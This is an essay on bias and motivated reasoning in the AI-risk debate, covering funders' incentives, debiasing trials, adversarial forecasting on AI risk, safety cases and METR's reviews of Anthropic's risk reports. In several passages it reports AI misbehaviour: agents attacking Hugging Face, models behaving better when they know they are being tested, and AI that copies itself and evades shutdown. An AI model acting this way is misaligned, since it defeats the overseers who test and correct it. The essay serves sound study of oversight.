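Critics can ask similar questions about people who warn against AI, starting with who funds them. A few donors who fear AI pay for much of the work on its dangers. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A researcher who depends on such grants might find it hard to say publicly that the danger is small.

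The people who warn about AI overlap with those who build it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. The disclosure let outsiders take these ties into account but didn't remove them.

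Alexander's examples are the best answer to the charge that people warn about AI for money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Neither can have done this for a non-profit salary. But the examples cover only people who could have earned a fortune at an AI company. For a young policy researcher without such an offer, grant-funded research on AI risk may be the best-paid job available.

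Some donors have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about AI risk and gave its top prizes to two essays that challenged common arguments for alarm. One argued that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other that human evolution gave no reason to expect AI to suddenly escape its training. The prizes are some evidence that the donors wanted the truth, but a few prizes are a weaker incentive than the salaries many people depend on.

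Identity may matter more than money, and Yudkowsky's career shows how hard it can become to give up being the person who foresaw the catastrophe. He helped found what is now MIRI in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, then decided within a few years that it would probably be disastrous. Admitting that his first plan was dangerous must have been hard, and it counts in his favour. But he has now been warning people for more than twenty years, and a second reversal would be much harder.

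People who build AI can show this kind of pride too. Goertzel begins his attack on Amodei by saying that people who had worked on AGI from the start "always knew this moment would come".

Selection can make a field look unanimous even if no one in it is biased. If only 5 per cent of 10,000 engineers thought AI likely to cause a catastrophe, those 500 people could fill every job at the organisations that warn about it, and nearly everyone there would agree. Arguments go through a similar selection. The forecaster Nuño Sempere complained in a 2023 essay that a small community had spent years producing arguments that AI was dangerous, while no comparable group had worked on the opposite case. He later co-founded Sentinel, the forecasting group that brought forward its date for superhuman AI in 2026.

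Hinton's and Bengio's alarm is harder to explain this way, because both spent decades building AI before they became worried. But anyone who cites them should also mention LeCun, who has similar experience and does not share their alarm. With thousands of experienced AI scientists to choose from, campaigners on either side could always find a few impressive converts.

The last charge is that campaigners use the size of the stakes to excuse ordinary wrongs. Some campaigners have accused their own allies of this, saying they hide how alarmed they are to keep their influence over companies and politicians. The politicians then underestimate how worried their advisers are, and other campaigners who are more honest sound like extremists.

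The most notorious possible example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He promised large sums to causes that included preventing an AI catastrophe, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit his utilitarian ethics, in which only the total good mattered. But after FTX collapsed, he told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, and he has denied that he meant to defraud anyone. He may have excused his conduct by appealing to great aims, or he may have used those aims to look respectable, but neither reading is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

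Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the employees' petition of July 2026, gives a simpler account of why people warn about AI. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he says that he signed the petition because he agreed with it, and that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suggests that critics look for hidden motives partly out of fear, since it would be disturbing if so many people really believed the situation was this serious. He may be right on both points, but sincerity doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because people who deceive themselves are also sincere. His guess about the critics' motives is also as hard to test as their guesses about his.

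### What a charge of bias can prove

A determined critic can find an interest behind every position in this dispute, and usually also a fact that fits the suspicion badly.

| Person | Position in 2026 | Interest a critic could name | Fact that fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Companies should slow down together | Anthropic was ahead | He had similar fears before he had a company |
| Huang | The warnings are "made up" | Nvidia sells chips to AI companies | He would shut companies that can't contain their models |
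| LeCun | Not worried | He runs an AI company | He was not worried before he founded it |
| Coxon | Both leading companies are reckless | Public attention | He probably gave up millions in shares |
| Lifland | Pause as soon as possible | His organisation is known for its warnings | It publishes dated forecasts that could embarrass it |

Someone who wants a conclusion to be true may still have a good argument for it. All five have an interest in what they claim, but that isn't enough to refute them, since Coxon and Huang can't both be wrong. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that AI leaders may be warning for selfish reasons, but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

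A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take their word for something. Suppose an impartial adviser warns about 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 20 per cent of safe ones. Her warning has a Bayes factor of 4, so it would raise a 50 per cent probability of danger to 80 per cent. A second adviser, whose funding depends on public alarm, warns about 95 per cent of dangerous systems and 60 per cent of safe ones. Her warning has a Bayes factor of about 1.6, so it would raise the same probability to only 61 per cent. Listeners are right to trust the second warning less, but they would be wrong to treat it as a sign of safety, because she is still more likely to warn about a dangerous system than a safe one.

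The same bias makes her reassurance stronger evidence. She calls 40 per cent of safe systems safe but only 5 per cent of dangerous ones, so when she says a system is safe, the probability that it is safe rises to 89 per cent (odds of 8 to 1), compared with 80 per cent (4 to 1) when the impartial adviser says so. This is why a statement against the speaker's interest is good evidence. When an AI company's employee gains from calling its systems safe, a warning from that employee is stronger evidence than a reassurance.

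It is often unclear whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence reflected badly on his employer and on his own department's progress. But a department with an unsolved problem may also get a larger budget. Most of the dispute over whether AI companies gain from frightening people is about whether readers should correct for a motive to overstate the risks or a motive to understate them.

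A speaker's motives matter much less once the speaker offers evidence that others can check. Anyone with access to the records of the Hugging Face attack could examine what the agents did, regardless of how Amodei felt about OpenAI. A biased witness may still choose which records to show, as Kunda's account would predict, so a known motive is a good reason to look for records that were left out.

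Giving up millions of dollars for a view is good evidence of sincerity, because few people would do it for a view they thought false. But a sincere person can be wrong, and giving up the money may make it harder to change their mind later, because they would have to admit that they gave it up for nothing. Coxon's beliefs when he resigned are therefore better evidence than his beliefs five years later. People who stayed because they found the same evidence reassuring also made a judgement, but news stories rarely cover them.

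Predictions can test a person's accuracy as well as their sincerity. Amodei's fear in 2017 that companies would race and neglect safety now looks perceptive, although he has since helped to lead one of the companies in the race. In September 2026, he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents with aims like those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. If no system can do anything like that by September 2027, people should trust his next warning less. But he wrote only that it "could" happen, so he and his critics would need to agree beforehand on what would count as his being wrong.

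## Trials of methods that individuals can use

People who suspect they are biased often resolve to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared that approach with a more specific instruction. In one of its experiments, supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated studies of whether it deters murder, as participants had in a 1979 experiment. According to *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), the researchers told some participants to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

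The participants who tried to be objective were as biased as those in the original experiment. Those who imagined the opposite result did not favour the studies they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme. The second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, also found that considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair. The two experiments by Lord and colleagues had 150 participants in total.

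Two findings count against the explanation that people evened out their ratings because they took a hint from the question. The instruction to be fair contained at least as strong a hint, and it failed. Considering the opposite also helped when the researchers gave no instruction and used materials that made the opposite possibility stand out.

Stafford finds this encouraging because it suggests that people want the truth and only lack a method for finding it. That may be too generous, since telling people to be fair doesn't remove their wish for a particular answer, and a pointed question may work by making that wish harder to satisfy.

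Other researchers have had some success with similar instructions. In a real-world study of anchoring, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested number influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it. Wolfe and Britt, in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, asked 86 people to write essays for or against a proposal. Participants told to research both sides used more of the other side's information. One benefit reported in 1984, preventing unwelcome evidence from pushing people further in the opposite direction, may matter less than it seemed to. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign of this effect in three large survey experiments, so there may usually be little of it to prevent.

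An unbiased person can also fail the test of considering the opposite. Ana had no wish for the AI system to be safe, but she still had good reason to trust the safety test more when it reported "safe" than if it had reported danger. Considering the opposite works best for judging features that anyone can see, such as the number of cases in a study. Where possible, an engineer can do better by judging a test's design before she sees the results, as Celniker's participants did.

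### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied a bias that they could create in minutes by randomly assigning students to one side of a legal dispute. They gave the students 27 pages about a real collision between a motorcycle and a car, and assigned them to the side of either the injured motorcyclist or the driver. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first version, from 1993, which had 160 participants. The motorcyclist's side expected a judge to award $14,527 more than the driver's side did. Its estimate of what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement was $17,709 higher than the driver's side's estimate. Both gaps were large relative to the judge's award of $30,560.

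Ana and Ben could disagree about a test because they started with different beliefs, but starting beliefs can't explain the gap between these students, who had read the same pages and had no earlier connection with either side. An engineer assigned to defend her company's safety plan might overrate it in the same way, even if she had no opinion of it before.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. Each pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without one. The result counted towards the students' grades. Before negotiating, students in about half the pairs read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then wrote down the weaknesses in theirs.

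Nine of the 26 pairs who had not made these lists failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who had. The lists also cut the gap between the two sides' predictions of the award from $21,783 to $4,676. With so few pairs, the data are compatible with a remaining gap of anywhere from zero to about $17,000.

In an earlier experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein, telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor their chances of settling. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

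Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise online with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who played the lawyers instead of the people in the accident. They raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation and removed a sentence from the original instructions that they thought too suggestive. The original instructions, as they reproduce them, told students that the motorcyclist's side typically gave figures $20,000 higher, so some of the business students may simply have adjusted their answers by a similar amount.

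The table shows how much higher the motorcyclist's side's figures were than the driver's side's.

| Experiment | Question | Without a list of weaknesses | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | What will the judge award? | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | What will the judge award? | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | What would be fair? | $16,351 | $15,684 |

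The law students' lists removed the bias from their predictions, though there was less bias to remove, and the $8,172 gap could itself have been due to chance. The lists barely changed the students' own opinions of what was fair, which Stark and Milyavsky had asked for without mentioning a neutral third party.

This difference could matter for AI. Two engineers who list the weaknesses in their positions might agree on the chance that a system will help someone build a weapon, yet still disagree, in line with their loyalties, about whether it is "safe enough" to release. This extrapolates from an experiment about a traffic accident, but it suggests applying the method to predictions before verdicts.

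Stark and Milyavsky also measured how much the students disliked ambiguity and wanted a clear answer of any kind. The students who most wanted a clear answer were the most biased, but the lists seemed to help them as much as the rest.

The worst result came when other researchers tried a similar method on practising lawyers with real cases, and it did not reduce their overconfidence. The researchers suggested that people may resist such methods more when they have more invested in the outcome. AI founders are more like these lawyers than like students with an invented client, because they too have a real stake in the outcome.

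### Training in games and forecasting

Considering the opposite and listing weaknesses help only if people remember to do them. Training might make better reasoning a habit. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch a video that taught them about several biases. The game gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes. One version covered the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better, and confirmation bias.

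A single session with a training game reduced people's bias scores by at least 32 per cent immediately afterwards and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later, a long follow-up for this kind of experiment. Training videos reduced the scores by at least 19 per cent at both times. But the researchers tested people on the same biases the training had covered, so people may have recognised what they were supposed to avoid.

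Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the training had an effect when nothing reminded people of it. All 290 graduate students took the training and solved a business case, but the timetable meant that some did the training first and others did the case first. The students did not know that the two were connected. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Officials had looked for a link between cold weather and damage to the rockets' seals, but they studied the flights with damage and neglected those without, which would have revealed the pattern.

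Trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis. This is the best evidence that debiasing training carries over to a different task, although it comes from one case and relies on a timetable, which is a weaker safeguard than random assignment. The students also had no stake in a real launch. An official who had promised Congress a launch date would have had a reason to ignore the undamaged flights even after playing the training game.

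Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, tested whether training improves forecasts of real events. For four years, volunteers in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies estimated the probabilities of political and economic events around the world. Some received less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Their error scores were 6 to 11 per cent lower than those of untrained forecasters.

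These scores were based on the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If someone gives a 55 per cent chance to something that then happens, the squared error is 0.45², or about 0.20. Reducing that error by 10 per cent is equivalent to having said 57 per cent. A government that relies on thousands of forecasts should want that improvement, which takes only an hour's work. But it would do little to close the gap between someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent.

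The tournament provides little evidence about motivated reasoning, because most of the volunteers presumably didn't care who won a foreign election. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd also doubts that the skills of the best forecasters carry over well to AGI. They developed those skills on shorter-range questions, mostly about familiar kinds of events, and could learn from the results. The training may still help with narrower questions about AI, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by next June.

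### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA to help intelligence analysts avoid confirmation bias. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, then all the evidence, and marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation gets little weight. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

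Trials of this method have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use it or not. The analysts who used it skipped some steps, and the evidence that it reduced their confirmation bias was mixed. The method may also have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

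One possible reason is that a mark in a table loses information. Suppose that 90 per cent of careful AI companies would pass an outside inspection, but so would 45 per cent of careless ones. A pass then doubles the odds that a company is careful, and two independent passes multiply the odds by four, which raises a 50 per cent probability to 80 per cent. An analyst might ignore a pass because it is consistent with both kinds of company. Writing down the percentages would keep the information, but the analyst would have to guess them, and what the analyst wants to be true can influence the guesses.

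### Working through a job offer

The engineer with an offer from an AI company could use several of these methods. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the company is careful, and has decided to accept only if she still puts the chance above 50 per cent after further checks. She plans to ask former employees whether managers ever cut safety testing short to meet a launch date.

Before she calls them, she writes down how likely she is to hear such a story. She guesses 20 per cent if the company is careful and 70 per cent if it is careless. Hearing one would multiply her odds that the company is careful by 2/7, which would reduce her estimate from 70 per cent to 40, and she would turn the job down. If she heard no such story, her estimate would rise to 86 per cent.

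Suppose she does hear such a story. Without the note, she might tell herself that deadlines are tight everywhere, and that even a careful company would have a 60 per cent chance of producing one. Her estimate would then fall only to 67 per cent, and she would take the job. With the note, she can still raise the 20 per cent to 60, but she has to explain what she has learned about careful companies since yesterday.

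Next, she lists the weaknesses in the case for accepting. Her work might speed up the company's research more than it makes the results safer. She might also find it hard to leave after a year on three times her current salary. The law students' results suggest she should turn vague judgments into predictions where she can. "Is this a responsible company?" could become "Will it delay a release for safety reasons within the next year?" If she is leaning towards refusing because her friends disapprove of AI companies, she should list the weaknesses in the case for refusing.

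Finally, she imagines in some detail what she would do if she reached the conclusion she doesn't want. She would keep her current job, tell the recruiter on Monday, and perhaps look for safety work at a university. Someone who warns about AI for a living could imagine deciding that the danger was small, and work out how to tell colleagues and where to apply for another job.

Herd recommends this last step, which Yudkowsky has called leaving a line of retreat. The step fits Bénabou's model, in which people deny bad news because they dread what it means. If the engineer sees that she could live with refusing, she has less to dread. But picturing the loss of her salary could also make that loss feel more painful, and none of the trials described here tested which effect is stronger.

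The first two steps have better, but indirect, support. Laboratory participants who had a record of their earlier reasoning were less prone to hindsight bias, the belief that one knew the answer all along. Lists of weaknesses improved students' predictions. None of these experiments involved a decision that would change the participant's life.

### Advice written for people who work on AI

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang, cognitive scientists at Carleton University, extend Yudkowsky's chapter on bias and global risks. They go through about twenty biases, suggest how each might affect decisions about AI, and look for remedies. Some are for individuals, and others are for organisations to build into their procedures. For example, a forecaster can record the reasons for a prediction, and a company can require every team to do the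 same.

The biases were chosen because they seemed relevant to AI, so the list doesn't show which ones affect AI developers. The evidence for many of the remedies comes from trials in other fields. Herd draws on personal experience as well as the research literature, and calls the resulting advice speculative.

| Advice | Given by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record the reasons for a forecast when making it | Davies and Roy-Stang | Reduced hindsight bias in a laboratory trial |
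| Study definitions and examples of errors about probability | Davies and Roy-Stang | Reduced such errors among operations managers |
| Get feedback on whether one's confidence is justified | Davies and Roy-Stang | Reduced overconfidence but left a good deal of it |
| Compare how many people each option would affect | Davies and Roy-Stang | Conjecture as a cure for scope neglect |
| State probabilities as ranges | Herd | Conjecture |
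| Separate one's own view from the view after deferring to others | Herd | Conjecture, though it would reduce double counting |
| Notice discomfort when an argument is unwelcome | Herd | Conjecture |

Davies and Roy-Stang found that warnings about a bias only sometimes help. Operations managers made fewer errors after reading definitions and examples, but awareness of anchoring doesn't protect people from it, and a warning about following the herd didn't change people's financial decisions. Perhaps the managers benefited because the examples showed them a better way to reason. Davies and Roy-Stang found no remedy for some biases, including people's tendency to overestimate their self-control.

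A lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its consequences did not change the priorities of Coleman's participants, which suggests that advice to compare the numbers affected may not be enough to overcome scope neglect. The advice may work better for a team that has to calculate the figures before it can approve a project.

Herd recommends saying "10 to 30 per cent" instead of "maybe 20 per cent", because listeners often forget the "maybe" and are more likely to remember the uncertainty if they hear a range. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a spread of dates for when AI will automate programming, but other people repeat them as a single year. Herd adds that a range such as "two to four years" may come from a thorough model of everything that affects the date or from a wild guess, so the speaker should say which.

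Giving an estimate as a range doesn't solve overconfidence, because people make their ranges too narrow. Davies and Roy-Stang note that when people are 98 per cent sure their range contains the true figure, it may do so only about 68 per cent of the time. A range also doesn't correct a bias in one direction. If the evidence justifies an estimate of 50 per cent, someone whose hopes have lowered hers to 20 per cent gains little accuracy by saying "10 to 30".

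Eve could have separated her own view from the one she held after deferring to others, but this is hard to do properly. Herd concedes that nobody can fully remove the influence of people they respect. An engineer could make the separation easier by writing down her estimate before asking her colleagues for theirs.

The advice about discomfort comes from Herd's own habits. Herd sometimes feels reluctant to engage with an argument and can often trace this to dislike of the people who make it, or to how upsetting it would be if they were right. Herd doesn't know how often noticing this catches an important bias. Discomfort is also a poor guide to which arguments deserve more time, because the committed students in Taber and Lodge's experiments already spent longer on arguments they disliked, mostly finding fault with them. Noticing comfort may be at least as useful. Herd warns that people tend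 to stop thinking once they reach a conclusion they like, even if every earlier step was sound.

None of the trials described here tested these methods on people making real decisions about AI. Davies and Roy-Stang call for field experiments at AI companies, government agencies and safety organisations. In a simple one, engineers about to test a new model would predict the results, and a randomly chosen half would first list reasons their expectations might be wrong. Researchers could compare the two groups' accuracy within weeks. They could also check whether the lists helped engineers who had built the model as much as those who had not, which would show whether the method still works for people with a stake in the results.

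## Methods for organisations and opposing camps

People rarely think that they themselves need to list the weaknesses in their own case. An organisation doesn't have to rely on them noticing this, because it can ask people who want the opposite answer to check the work, or settle a question before anyone knows which answer will be convenient.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. This makes it harder for either side to explain away the results.

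### Sceptics and worriers in the same study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. In a tournament the year before, all eleven had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first members of this group.

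Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each summarised the other's views. The sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

Almost nobody changed their mind much. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate caused little of even this change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

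Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

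The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's estimates for 2100. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, five of which are shown in the table. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't combine exactly.

| Possible outcome by 2030 | Chance of it (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's estimate of catastrophe (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe (if yes / if no) |
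|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
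| The American government requires testing before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was among those whose answers would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides. If METR found that AI had the abilities in question, the typical sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. But the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, so for the median pair of opponents the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

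Sceptics could hardly have expected their estimates to change more, so expecting small changes doesn't show that they were closed-minded. If someone thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, she can't also think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will later put it above 1 per cent. If she did, her estimate today would have to be higher than 0.1 per cent.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would react strongly to a change among alignment researchers, while the typical sceptic would not react. Group loyalty would produce this pattern, but so would sensible people trusting certain colleagues to notice new evidence, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is more likely. They add that so little convergence after so much discussion raises the question of how far explicit argument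 drives these beliefs, and they mention motivated reasoning as one alternative. Ana and Ben could have argued about their safety test for eight weeks with much the same result, so the project can't distinguish bias from different starting beliefs.

Some forecasts from these circles can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved, and that the experts had also been far too cautious. These misses are a reason to put less trust in the sceptics' short-range forecasts about AI. They don't settle the larger dispute, because participants had said beforehand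 that most milestones of this kind would hardly change their views.

The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the relevant kind, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face is also relevant, but breaking into a company is only part of what the question covers. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that people might also interpret a result differently. On hearing that an AI had resisted being switched off, a worried person might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might assume it had met the criteria only on a technicality.

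Researchers in other fields have had somewhat better results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34 per cent reported a change of belief on one side or the other, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent called it complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment on the point in dispute, which is impossible for a question about the year 2100. The AI project instead produced a dated record of forecasts. The sceptics will have to explain what was wrong with their own forecast if METR reports those three abilities and they stay at 0.1 per cent.

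### A safety case and its challengers

A company that wants to release a powerful system may write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The writers work for the company, know the conclusion before they start, and look for whatever supports it. Kunda thought that people who want to reach a particular conclusion do much the same thing without noticing. A safety case can therefore be motivated reasoning even when everyone who worked on it is honest.

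Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws. This gives challengers an incentive opposed to that of the safety case's author, who succeeds by completing the case.

Small biases matter here because a safety case often needs many claims to be true at once. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components, taken from an argument that an AI system could not help anyone much with cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. Suppose the evidence for each component really justified only 97 per cent. A team that rounded each one up by about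 two points would report 95 per cent confidence when it should have reported 81. No single exaggeration would look like much. (The sum assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim would be sturdier.)

Opposite biases don't automatically cancel. A challenger who gets credit for every objection will raise trivial ones, so somebody has to decide which objections matter. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much they would reduce confidence, how likely they are to be right and how much work they would take to resolve. If the developer does the ranking, its wishes will again influence which objections count.

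### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reader can check a company's assessment of its own risks, as METR did for Anthropic. In the company's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. METR read unredacted drafts of the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with that assessment.

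Later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) objected mainly to how much Anthropic relied on its alignment tests, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were not about to automate AI research dangerously. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

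In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though the company thought the evidence could still support the older rating. METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), that October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave.

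This difference matters for judging the next model. Barrett and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is unable to do harm from arguments that its developer can control it or that it can be trusted. An argument from inability no longer holds once a more capable system arrives. A reader who saw only that METR and Anthropic both called the risk "low" might expect the next system to be low-risk too, but METR's reasoning gives little support for that.

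In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside reviewers with no stake in the release ought to find such omissions.

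The review was also limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Access increased the following month, but less of the evidence was made public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also suited Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

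A companion review covered what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report said AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the speedup was plausibly above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

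The public wording was defensible, and it leaned the way the company would have preferred. If the uncertainty around 1.97 had a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, the true figure would have about a 44 per cent chance of being above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance without making it small.

Some critics doubt that METR's agreement with Anthropic means much, because the two may want similar things. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares offices with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any powers it has.

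These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They are weaker evidence that it simply approves what its friends write, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. Loyalty could still affect the final verdict, where there is most room for judgement. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while finding fault with the arguments for them. That could be because the conclusions were right, or because its reviewers found it easier to criticise a method than to call a friend's company dangerous.

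Ajeya Cotra works with METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the company. Those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from rapid development than employees do. Cotra also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, and that outsiders should put more effort into producing new evidence than into checking old arguments. Anthropic's redactions in November show how far a company can limit what evaluators publish.

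### Thresholds fixed in advance

Before she heard any story about rushed safety tests, the engineer with the job offer wrote down how she would interpret one. A company can do something similar by announcing that it won't release a model with a certain ability unless certain protections are in place. When it sets this threshold, it doesn't yet know which models will cross it or how much money a delay would cost. Kunda's review gives a reason to expect this to help, since people flattered themselves less once experimenters had defined a trait precisely.

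Some evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since other things changed over those decades and perhaps the easy discoveries had run out. But a researcher who can choose the outcome after seeing the data has many more chances to find a benefit.

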